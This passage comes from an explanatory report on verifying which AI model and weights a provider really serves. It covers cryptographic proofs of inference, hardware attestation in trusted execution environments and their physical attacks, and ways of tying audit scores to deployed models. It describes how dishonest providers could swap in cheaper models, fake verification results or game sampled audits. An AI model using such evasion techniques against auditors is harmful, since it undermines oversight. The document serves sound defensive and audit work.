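4. The random numbers determine a series of spot calculations that combine many steps of the run at once. The provider sends the results, with evidence that they agree with the commitments. This is the proof.
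5. The bank checks the proof against the published commitment, the application and the answer.

A simple check on multiplication shows why a few random calculations can stand in for billions of steps. Most of an LLM's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider reports that multiplying the weights *W* by the input *X* gives *Y*. The verifier picks a row of random numbers *r* and tests whether

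*rY* = (*rW*)*X*

Computing each side takes far less work than the full multiplication. If any number in *Y* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. In whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a prime *p*, a wrong *Y* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. One of the newest systems uses a prime for which this bound is about one in two billion, and the real systems draw their random numbers from a much larger range.

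This check still requires someone to compute *rW* from the weights. Proof systems use related but more elaborate techniques, in which the provider supplies such values and uses the commitment to show that they are correct. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider also masks these values so that the proof reveals nothing about the weights, which can be a company's main asset.

### What a proof costs

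An early system took 41 minutes to prove one run of a small image model. By 2025, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, could prove a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in about 22 seconds. Proofs were still far from practical for models that a bank might use. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) measured a proof time of 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They said that proofs typically took at least 1,000 times as long as the computation itself.

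Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, are far ahead of this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which its developers demonstrated on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, rather than on Claude. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation. For Sable, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times.

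In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) made a different trade-off by splitting a run of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 into 163 parts and proving only five of them.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 7B | one pass through the model | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| Seal, Then Sample | Llama 2 70B | 5 of 163 parts of a run | 1,259 s | 4.3 MiB | 46 s |
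| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | one token after a 1,024-token prompt | 59 s | 18.8 MB | about 21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 32B | a whole 4,096-token exchange | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s |

A MiB is about 5 percent more than a megabyte. The FlashProve times come from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that is separate from the Llama model of the same name. The systems ran on different hardware, so small differences between the rows don't mean much.

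The two leading systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, though an optional mode checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. It doesn't check the random choice of words, and if a provider cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. A bank could therefore lose a final paragraph that said the applicant's income was unconfirmed, and the check would still pass. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the point where the answer stops. (This comparison is Solberg's, and he built Sable.)

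On the other hand, FlashProve hides the weights, unlike Sable. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs like Sable's, or two months of the bank's applications, would leak a closed model's weights. He recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve's developers also used a computer to check their proof that the protocol is secure, although they checked the programs that carry it out only by testing them.

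Sable's 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public chip prices. The bank's applications are longer, at about 22,000 tokens each including the answer. The longest sequence Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens, which took 398 seconds. By extrapolation from his timings, proving one application would cost about 40 cents and take nine minutes. Proving all 10,000 would cost around $4,000 a month, on top of the roughly $80 the bank would pay for a cheap hosted model. That seems high for text processing but low compared with the sums at stake in a mortgage. The staff officer could also wait nine minutes for a plan that used to take the staff much longer, unless the plan needed dozens of separately proved exchanges.

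FlashProve couldn't do the same job yet, because its published tests stop at 1,024 tokens and one set of pay slips and bank statements is far longer. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of the system as "intermediate progress", which seems fair. But the gap has narrowed quickly. FAR.AI's report on its *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) says recent advances make it increasingly plausible that providers will be able to prove answers from the most capable models in real time within a few years.

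### The model that gets proved is a modified one

These systems work with whole numbers, because rounding that varies from run to run can't be proved exactly. So the provider first has to convert the model to an integer version. That version rounds many of the original's numbers more coarsely, so it is in effect a slightly different model.

Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5 32B with the original on Wikipedia passages and found that both ranked the same next token highest 86.3 percent of the time. FlashProve's version of Llama differed from the 16-bit original on 6.8 percent of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. Lim and Yong measured about 85 percent agreement for a small Llama model, after an earlier conversion had made it output nonsense. A proof of that nonsense output would still have been valid, because the committed weights did produce it.

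Test scores fall less than these percentages might suggest. On two newer Qwen models, Sable's version scored within 1.7 points of the original on a test of general knowledge and one of school mathematics. But a bank that had validated the ordinary version would also have to validate the integer version. The provider would have to serve the integer version to customers too, because if it answered with the ordinary model and proved a separate integer run, the proof would be about a computation the bank never used.

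In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) is trying to remove this problem by proving answers produced by ordinary serving software, including the effect of hidden prompts, without revealing those prompts. So far, one proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights takes 450 seconds, and the argument that this version hides everything it should is incomplete.

### Cheaper and weaker proofs

Lim and Yong's method takes less computation because it leaves most of the run unproved. The provider commits to the numbers at the boundaries between all 163 parts, then proves the first part, the last part and three random ones from the remaining 161. If exactly one of those 161 is wrong, the proof has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9 percent, of covering it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take 160 independent audits of the same fault.

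If the random choice of which parts to check depends only on the provider's own commitments, the provider can also cheat by faking one part and trying different fakes until that part isn't chosen. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2. To prevent this, the auditor has to record one set of commitments before supplying the random numbers.

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the work further. The provider commits to all the activations, and the verifier picks a random path from the output back to the input. At each step on the path, it recomputes one activation from the ones before it:

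*a*ⱼ = *φ*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢⱼ are the weights of the promised model and *φ* is a fixed function. Activations from a substantially different model won't fit these weights. The provider needs milliseconds where a full proof takes minutes. In their experiments the check never missed a very different model, and the forgeries they tried all failed. But they haven't shown that every forgery would fail, and the method isn't designed to detect a lightly quantized copy.

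*Maverick* gives the customer's computer more to do. For Llama 4, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data, including random projections of the weights similar to *rW* above, and uses them to check the server's multiplications as they arrive. The server does no extra work. Someone with access to the weights must prepare the projections, so the customer of a closed model would need the developer's help.

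### Which method suits which buyer

| | Repeat run | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hold the weights | the verifier as well as the provider | only the provider |
| What the provider must do | accept the bank's seed and share its sampling method | publish a commitment, serve an integer model and produce proofs |
| Cost to check one application | about 7 cents | about 40 cents |
| Cost to check 59 | about $4 | about $23 |

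The repeat-run figures assume $3 per million tokens, in line with the "few dollars" that Karvonen and colleagues give for running a modern LLM. The figures exclude the cost of engineers to set up the verifier's copy. That would probably be the largest expense, though an auditor could spread it over many banks.

For an open model, repeating the computation takes less computing power than proving it, and the tools already exist. A bank can't repeat a run of Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so a proof is the only option of the two unless the developer gives an auditor access to the weights. No proof system in the table covers either model. The provider has to cooperate in both cases, and a reseller that hides its suppliers has a strong reason to refuse.

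Proofs are better for old decisions because anyone can check a stored proof years later, even if the provider has deleted the weights. The bank would have to store a lot of data, though. At Sable's proof size for a 4,096-token exchange, 10,000 proofs fill about 1.4 terabytes, and longer applications would need more.

Both methods check the computation from a given input, so the verifier has to know the full input. If the provider adds a hidden system prompt, the verifier's rerun will start from the wrong text and may raise an alarm even if the provider used the right model. A proof can include the hidden prompt, but the bank would then know only that the right model ran with instructions the bank hasn't seen. The input also includes any documents the service looks up. A proof could show the staff officer that the named model planned the route from a particular road database, but if that database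 is out of date, the plan could still send the brigade over a collapsed bridge.

The bank also has to connect the commitment to the model it tested. Lim and Yong write that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". With an open model, the bank or an auditor can compute the commitment from the published files. With a closed model, the provider could commit to a cheaper model from the start and give a valid proof for every later answer. To rule this out, the bank can require proofs during its own mortgage tests and check that later answers come with proofs against the same commitment. It could also ask for a proof of the developer's benchmark scores, which South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how to produce. If the weights under that commitment passed the bank's tests, a valid proof means that the same weights processed the application.

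## Hardware that reports which model it loaded

Proving mathematically which weights produced an answer takes a lot of computation. A provider can offer evidence with much less computation by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The chip encrypts the program's memory so that even the operating system can't read it, and it can produce an attestation, a signed report of what it loaded. The bank then relies on the chip maker's key and on software it can inspect, instead of on the provider's word.

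Cai and colleagues explain that an LLM needs two protected areas because its calculations run on a graphics chip (GPU) while the program that controls them runs on an ordinary processor (CPU). On the CPU, the provider starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside encrypted memory. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. For the GPU, NVIDIA offers a matching protected mode on its H100 and newer B200 chips.

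### From start-up to signed answer

Designs differ in the details, but a full version works like this:

1. The provider starts the confidential virtual machine. The CPU hashes the code and settings that the machine starts with. This hash is the measurement.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode and produces its own signed report, which shows that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip in that mode.
3. The serving software loads the model's weights and hashes them.
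4. The software generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
5. The bank sends a random number. The CPU signs a report that contains the measurement, the hash of the weights, the public key and the bank's number.
6. The bank checks that the signing key traces back to the chip maker, and compares the two hashes with the values it expects.
7. The software signs each answer with its private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key from the report.

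The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. Without it, a provider could start the right model once, save the report, and show it to customers for months.

In symbols, let *C* be the code and settings, *W* the weights, *N* the bank's number and *H* the hash function. Let *k* be the chip's signing key, and let *a* and *A* be the software's private and public keys. The report is

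*R* = Signₖ(*H*(*C*), *H*(*W*), *A*, *N*)

If the bank sends application *x*, the provider adds system prompt *s*, and the model answers *y*, the signature on the answer is

*σ* = Signₐ(*H*(*W*), *x*, *s*, *y*)

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a similar system. The system hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the hash for every answer, so hashing adds no overhead to individual answers.

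The CPU measures the serving software, and that software, not the chip, hashes the model's weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) states that the verifier can trust the hash because it trusts the code that computed it. A dishonest provider could write a server that loads a small model and inserts the hash of a large one into the report, and the chip would sign it. But that server's measurement would differ from the honest server's, so the bank would notice if it checked the measurement as well as the hash.

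Some serving software can round the weights to lower precision after reading them from the disk. The file's hash would then match the full-precision model, even though a quantized one produced the answers. To rule this out, the measurement has to cover the setting that turns the rounding on.

Instead of signed answers, the bank could use an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine. That would show the bank which model was answering, but the bank couldn't prove it to anyone else later. Both ends of an ordinary encrypted connection share the same session keys, so a regulator couldn't tell whether the model or the bank wrote the text. A signed answer, stored with its report, could still serve as evidence if an applicant disputed a refusal two years later.

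### Where the expected values come from

The bank needs reference values to compare the hashes with. For the GPU, *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a comparison with a "golden measurement" of a chip in its proper state. The manufacturer has to supply this measurement.

The provider should publish the serving software's source code and the measurement, or fingerprint, of the finished program. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an auditor matching the hardware's report against these published fingerprints. The match means little unless outsiders can rebuild the program from its source and get the same fingerprint, because the provider could otherwise publish the source code of one program and the fingerprint of another.

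Anyone can compute the expected hash of an open model's weights by downloading the files. A signed list of file hashes, as described under version numbers and signed files, would also work. For a closed model, only the developer can supply the hash. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one hash and checking that the hash never changes. This would detect an update under the same name, but it wouldn't show that the hash belonged to the named model. As with a commitment in a mathematical proof, the bank can partly make up for this by recording the hash during its own mortgage tests.

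Software updates change the measurement too, so a bank that approved only one measurement could get many alarms, as it would with OpenAI's system fingerprint. Attestation has an advantage over the fingerprint if it reports the code and the weights separately. The bank could then see that only the software had changed and decide whether to accept the new software or test again.

Attestation would have helped with only some of Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025. If the measurement had covered the servers' settings, customers could have seen that some requests were reaching servers set up for longer documents. Attestation would not have revealed the compiler bug, because nobody yet knew about the fault and everyone would have accepted the faulty software as the expected version.

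### What it costs in speed

Cai and colleagues ran the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on one H100, with and without the protections. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 2.88 percent, from 971 to 943 tokens a second. The wait for the first token rose by 16.18 percent, but only from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, throughput fell by 15.38 percent. Throughput therefore falls less on a busy server, and commercial providers try to keep their servers busy.

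Later tests have measured performance losses ranging from almost none to more than a third. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 as it switched between several models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) kept one model loaded and sent it requests at a steady rate. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used up to eight B200s.

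| Test | GPUs | Model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | one H100 | Llama 3 8B, 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | one H100 | several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Mistral 7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Qwen3 30B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen3 8B, standard software | 34–39% |
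| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen2.5 72B, patched software | mostly about 1%, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), tuned | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), tuned | 2.8–3.6% |

(Two of the H100 papers state how much faster the unprotected server was, which gives larger percentages. The table converts these to the share of throughput lost.)

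Asad and Grunseid's measurements explain much of the spread. Calculations inside the GPU run at full speed, but encrypting what goes in and out causes delays. Each batch of instructions from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and copying data onto the GPU is 15 to 19 times slower. The slow copying hardly matters for a model that stays loaded, but it greatly slows a server that keeps swapping models. In the worst single-GPU case, the standard software made the GPU wait after every token, and a patch removed nearly all of the resulting slowdown.

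Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure. Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla Anonym suggest reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity for a setup like theirs, which seems a safer starting point for a provider that hasn't tuned its software.

The length of the answer also affects the slowdown. The bank's applications run to about 20,000 tokens each. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs, there was no measurable slowdown with inputs of 32,768 tokens and answers of 2,048. On four GPUs, with some optimisations switched off and answers of only 256 tokens, the loss was 11.4 percent for inputs of 16,000 tokens and 14.5 percent for 32,000. A bank that wants a written recommendation might therefore see a smaller loss than one that wants a one-line verdict. Splitting the model across the GPUs in a different way kept the loss to about 2 percent at both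 input lengths, though that test used another model.

The added cost is small. If the bank spends $80 a month on a hosted model and the provider passes on a 17.5 percent loss of throughput, the monthly bill rises by about $17. Proving every application mathematically would cost around $4,000.

### Who offers it

*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed documentation from 22 May 2026 for four large services: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock. None offered attested inference in its API, although Google and Amazon rent out protected machines separately. The paper attributes the gap in the APIs to product decisions, not missing technology. It also found that none of the services attached a hardware-backed certificate to each answer, which it judged would need more research.

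Anthropic and Google sign the reasoning their models return so that their systems can recognise that text when a customer's program sends it back. The signature doesn't let the customer check which weights produced the answer, though a customer could mistake it for proof of that.

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing Private Inference. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), a Chinese news report, the product is at the alpha stage and has no published price. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that customers' prompts and answers stay encrypted inside what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". Faisal also reports that OpenAI is adding capacity for a wider release but hasn't set a date.

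Anthropic has published research with the security company Pattern Labs on confidential inference. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* connects that work with SL5, a very demanding standard for protecting a developer's weights from theft. The enterprise scheme that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is about storage. It keeps customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, and sends safety alerts directly to them.

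Several smaller companies already sell attested inference, and Miller names Phala, NEAR AI and Venice. Miller estimates that these providers handle at most 0.5 percent of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. A bank willing to use an open model could also rent a protected machine and install the model itself. It could then use attestation to check that the cloud company had started the protected machine it was paying for.

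### Private does not mean identified

Vendors of most of these products promise that outsiders can't read the customer's data. A promise to serve the named model is separate, even though the same hardware and signed report can support both.

To check privacy, the bank needs to know that the code inside the protected machine doesn't leak the application, whichever weights that code loads. Checking identity requires the hash of the weights, and whether the code leaks prompts is irrelevant. A provider could therefore keep every application private while serving a cheaper model than the one in the contract.

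OpenAI's descriptions are about privacy. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced a companion system that looks for misuse across a customer's requests without letting staff read them, but the paper contains no commitment about which model answers. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI's Tetali presents attestation as a way to guarantee how data is "accessed and processed". The accounts of the November trial describe isolation of customer data and don't mention a hash of the weights. OpenAI could add one fairly easily, because it already needs attested code for the privacy guarantee. Until it does, a bank in the trial shouldn't assume that the attestation identifies the model.

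Agar, who works at the inference provider Chutes, complains that companies use "private AI inference" to mean different things: a dedicated endpoint, a deployment in the customer's own cloud account, or a TEE. Agar judges privacy by who can see the prompts, outputs, weights or memory while the model runs. That is a sensible test for privacy, but a service could pass it while running a substituted model.

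Phala's *OpenAI: GPT-5.4*, a product page dated 8 May 2026, shows how a buyer could confuse the two. It labels OpenAI's model "attestation: Intel TDX" and lists OpenAI as the provider. OpenAI's documentation from two weeks later did not describe any attested inference, so the protected machine probably relays requests to OpenAI. Such a relay could protect the prompt for part of its journey, but its attestation would prove nothing about the weights OpenAI runs.

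A bank can find out what it is buying by asking for a sample report and an explanation of every value in it. If the report has no hash of the weights, it doesn't identify the model. The bank should also ask whether the report covers the system prompt and filters, and whether the key in it signs each answer.

### The chip maker, the code and the building

In a later version of their paper, Cai and colleagues call TEEs a "practical and robust solution" to model substitution. TEEs are robust against a provider that only changes its software, but for protection beyond that, the bank has to trust several parties and a lot of code.

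The first party users have to trust is the chip maker, because anyone who holds its keys can create a report that looks genuine. A bank probably has little reason to worry that Intel or NVIDIA would help a provider pass off a cheaper model. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds network operators and abuse-monitoring systems to the list of things users still have to trust, although these matter more for privacy than for model identity.

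The attested code is a bigger worry, because the chip shows which code started but not whether that code has flaws. A confidential virtual machine contains an operating system as well as the serving software, and a flaw in either could let the provider interfere after the measurement. *EnclaveX* favours isolating individual components instead, which leaves less code to inspect.

Miller describes a recent case in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. The protected hardware may not have failed, since secrets can leak before they reach it or after they leave it. But the case is a reason for buyers to be careful, because an attestation covers one machine and a service usually has many more.

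Attestation is weakest against someone with physical custody of the server. In October 2025, academic teams published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that require opening the server and attaching equipment to its memory. Together they defeated protections from both Intel and AMD. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that sign Intel's attestation reports, so an attacker could produce a valid-looking report for software running with no protection. TEE.fail showed that this undermined NVIDIA's GPU protections too.

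Intel and AMD replied that the technology is not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. That is a fair answer for a customer who trusts the data centre and fears hackers, but it's less helpful for checking a model's identity, because the provider under suspicion may own the data centre. A chip maker can stop accepting a key once it learns that the key has leaked, but a provider that secretly extracted one would have no reason to tell anybody.

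As with substitution in general, the risk is greater with an anonymous reseller than with a large cloud company, which would need staff to tamper with servers and keep quiet about it. The bank can reduce the risk by choosing a provider that rents protected machines from a separate cloud company, so that cheating would require both companies to cooperate. A military command can keep the servers in its own guarded building, where the provider has no chance to open them.

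### A provider that checks itself

Ristea and Mavroudis raise the more basic objection that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Suppose the provider writes the serving software, publishes the expected values, and runs the web page that compares them with the chip's report. The provider could make that page show the bank a green tick whatever the chip reported.

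The bank can guard against a fake tick by running the comparison on its own computers. In Cai and colleagues' demonstration, the customer can download the signed report, the certificate and the start-up software, then check the signature and the measurement without the provider's help. The provider can't forge the chip maker's signature unless it has extracted a key.

It could still publish a misleading expected value. If the serving software were closed, the bank would know only that the same unknown program was running every day, and that program might insert a false hash of the weights. Open code reduces this risk because outsiders can check it for such a trick and rebuild the program to confirm its measurement. The weights can stay secret even if the code is public.

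Miller also describes public logs that keep the hardware reports and the changes to the code, so an auditor can later find out what ran on a given day. If the provider can't rewrite the log, it also can't give the bank one expected value and the auditor another without leaving a trace. If the provider switched to different software for an afternoon, the answers from that afternoon would either have no valid signature or have one that leads back to an unfamiliar measurement.

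These measures make it much harder to cheat in secret, but they depend on somebody reading the published code. That code can still contain backdoors, and Miller's article is a guide to looking for them. Few banks employ people who could find a well-hidden flaw in a model server, so most would have to hire an auditor, and do so again each time the provider released new software.

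## Tying test results to the model in use

Even if the hardware report checks out and the bank knows exactly which weights and software are running, it still doesn't know whether anyone has tested that combination on mortgage applications, or how well it did. Any test results are probably in a document that identifies the model by name, and the bank has to connect that document to the hashes in the hardware report.

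### What a test record has to contain

| Entry | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| Configuration | separate hashes of the weights, serving software, system prompt and filters, plus the settings |
| Test data | a hash of the file of 2,000 past applications, and how the bank chose them |
| Purpose | recommending approval or refusal of home mortgages, with a loan officer signing off |
| Date | when the tests ran, and when the approval expires |
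| Tester | the bank's own team or an outside auditor, and who paid |
| Result | the error rate, the pass mark set beforehand, and separate figures for groups such as self-employed applicants |
| Changes that void it | new weights, lower precision, a new system prompt and so on |

Separate hashes show which part has changed. Hashing the test data also lets the bank keep the applications secret and still show, years later, that it didn't drop the hard ones.

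The approved purpose is easy to leave vague. "Approved for lending" could cover business loans, even if nobody tested the model on them. A command that tested its planning model on road moves in Louisiana would have the same problem if it used the model to plan a brigade's operations in the Arctic, even though the hashes would still match.

Few providers of hosted models supply hashes. Without them, the bank can record only the snapshot name, the date, and a batch of answers to compare with later ones. This record is worth keeping, but it is much weaker than one that includes a hash.

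### Proving a test score

A provider that keeps its weights secret can announce any score it likes. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how it could prove the score instead, and later prove that the same weights could produce a particular answer. (A zkSNARK is a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.) It works like this:

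1. The provider converts the model into a fixed series of calculations. From these it makes a large key for producing proofs and a key of a few kilobytes for checking them.
2. The provider runs the model on a test set in the ordinary way and saves the inputs and outputs.
3. For each test case, it proves that the secret weights turn that input into that output. Every proof includes a hash of the weights.
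4. It publishes the proofs. Anyone can check them, confirm that the hash is the same throughout, and work out the score.
5. Months later, a customer who doubts an answer can challenge it. The provider then has to prove that weights with the same hash produce that answer from that input.

The hash in the last step ties a loan recommendation to the published score. South and colleagues tried the proofs on eight kinds of model, including these six:

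| Model | Weights | Time per proof | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 30 | 0.1 s | 715 kB |
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 276 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a tiny LLM | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

The nanoGPT figure is for a single token. Proving the model's one-word answers to 1,000 test applications would take 32 days, and nanoGPT is far too small to assess a mortgage. But the method was practical in 2024 for the regression formulas lenders have long used to score borrowers, since 1,000 proofs for a small one would take under two minutes.

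The provider must also decide how much to reveal. Publishing every output lets outsiders calculate figures the provider never reported, such as the error rate for each racial group. Publishing only a proof of the overall score keeps the outputs private but can hide bias. South and colleagues mention face recognition systems whose overall accuracy concealed much better results for white and male faces. A lender should insist on seeing every output, or at least a proved score for each group.

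A challenge shows that the provider has weights that can produce the answer, but the provider may have used a different model to produce it originally. If a cheap substitute gives the same one-word recommendation as the real model on 95 percent of applications, it will pass 95 percent of challenges. A substitute is much less likely to match longer answers by chance.

South and colleagues suggest rewarding customers whose challenges expose a mismatch. If each challenge costs the bank 40 cents and 5 percent of them succeed, a reward of $8 would cover its costs.

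### Choosing the test after the model is fixed

None of this prevents a provider from training its model on the test questions. The provider could then give a valid proof of an excellent score and serve the model it tested, even though that model does badly on other questions.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, deal with this by changing the order of events. The auditor first decides what to measure and which results would be acceptable. The developer then commits to its weights, and only after that does the auditor choose the test cases. If *θ* stands for the committed weights, *S* for the test cases and *L* for the measure, the developer proves that

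*v* = *L*(*θ*, *S*)

and the auditor accepts the model if the proof is valid and *v* falls within the agreed range.

The measure can be a fairness gap. Let *S*₀ be a set of applications from Black applicants and *S*₁ the same applications with the race changed to white. The gap is

*v* = *L*(*θ*, *S*₀) − *L*(*θ*, *S*₁)

where *L* is now the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Suppose the right recommendation for one such pair is "approve", and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 for the Black applicant and 0.9 for the white one. The losses are −ln 0.8 = 0.223 and −ln 0.9 = 0.105, so the gap is 0.118. An auditor could use this to look for the kind of bias that Bowen and colleagues found in mortgage underwriting, without ever seeing the weights.

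Generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the main components of each model and texts of 512 tokens. The bank's applications are about 40 times longer.

Proof systems for whole answers are now practical for these tests too. At the 40 cents and nine minutes per application estimated earlier for Sable, proving a test on 1,000 applications would cost about $400 and occupy one GPU for about six days. The bank could afford that for a test it runs once or twice a year. Other systems are slower. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives published proving times of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. At 0.9 seconds per token, the same test would take more than seven months.

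In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) want to extend the chain back to the training data, so that a customer could verify how the developer made the model as well as how it scored. When they wrote, proofs existed for individual stages, but they knew of nobody who had linked them all.

### Running the test inside protected hardware

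In South and colleagues' method, the provider sees the test questions. An auditor who wants to keep them secret, from a provider who wants to keep the weights secret, can use a TEE. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for this with three stages:

1. **Prepare (optional).** The provider sends its encrypted model into a TEE, which makes a quantized copy. The hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the two versions.
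2. **Audit.** The provider loads the model into a fresh TEE, and the auditor loads the test program and test data. The TEE runs the test and outputs one overall result. A signed statement ties that result to the hashes of the model, program and data, and goes into a public log.
3. **Use.** Another TEE fetches the statements from the log and loads the model, but stops if the model's hash doesn't match. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

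A bank that kept the last statement could show a court which audit result applied to the model that turned an applicant down. The third-stage check also catches honest mistakes, such as a technician loading last month's version.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a 4-bit copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12, or about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its price for a CPU without the enclave.)

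That concern about overhead is mostly out of date. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of a protected GPU at under 7 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one, though some of the measurements in the previous section were worse. Size was another obstacle. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) listed proof that "a specific safety evaluation was run" among the possible uses of TEEs, but described them as limited to one GPU. By August, Asad and Grunseid had exceeded that limit in tests with eight GPUs.

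The optional first stage is the weak point. Schnabl and colleagues intend it to let a provider audit the small copy and serve the full model, treating the audit result as an approximation. But the signed statement proves only that one version came from the other. On a general knowledge test, the 4-bit copy in the enclave got 51.4 percent right and the 16-bit model on the GPU got 58.9 percent, partly because the two setups also allowed different amounts of text. The audit therefore understated the served model's performance. On another test it could just as easily overstate it, so a bank should ask for an audit of the version it will use.

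The scores also show how noisy a short test is. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same 4-bit model on two other CPU setups and got 52.6 and 48.6 percent. With 500 questions per test, a difference of a few points can easily be due to chance. The small and full versions' toxicity rates, 2.4 and 2.6 percent, differ by one answer in 500.

### Three places where the link breaks

Ristea and Mavroudis describe three situations in which someone relies on an earlier test, and each goes wrong at a different point.

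Anyone repeating an evaluation needs to know whether the model has changed. Suppose a consultant reports that a hosted model misreads 2 percent of pay slips, and a bank repeats the test a month later and gets 5 percent. The consultant may have made a mistake, the bank may have run the test differently, or the provider may have changed the model. If both reports identify the model only by name, the bank can't tell which of these happened. If the reports also included hashes of the model, matching hashes would rule out a change to it, and the bank and the consultant could then compare methods.

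An audit also has to stay valid over time. Auditors often test a model through special access before its release, so their results may not apply to the public version if it is different, or to the model after a silent update. Ristea and Mavroudis read the EU AI Act as assuming that an audit stays informative until someone declares a change. If nobody does, the auditor can either retest on a fixed schedule or treat every answer as coming from an uncertified system. With quarterly retests, a change would go untested for six weeks on average, during which the bank would handle 15,000 applications.

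The last is comparing two hosts of one model. A bank might test a model through the developer's own service and then move to a cloud company for legal reasons. The earlier results still apply only if the second host runs the same configuration, and a shared model name doesn't establish that. The two Google routes to Gemini described earlier reported the same version but behaved very differently. If both hosts attested to their weights and filters, the bank could compare the hashes, but at present it will usually have to test again.

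Ristea and Mavroudis think behavioural fingerprints are good enough for repeating research, where nobody is trying to hide a change. For audits and comparisons between hosts, they want attestation, because a provider may gain from hiding a change. That seems right, but few providers offer attestation, so for now many banks will have to use fingerprints for all three purposes.

### When a change calls for new tests

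The simplest rule is that any change to a hash voids the approval. It is clear and easy to apply, but it would be impractical, because the bank would have to restart the approval process after every security patch. A commitment may also need replacing even if the weights stay the same. According to Solberg, one FlashProve commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs, after which the provider would presumably have to publish a new one.

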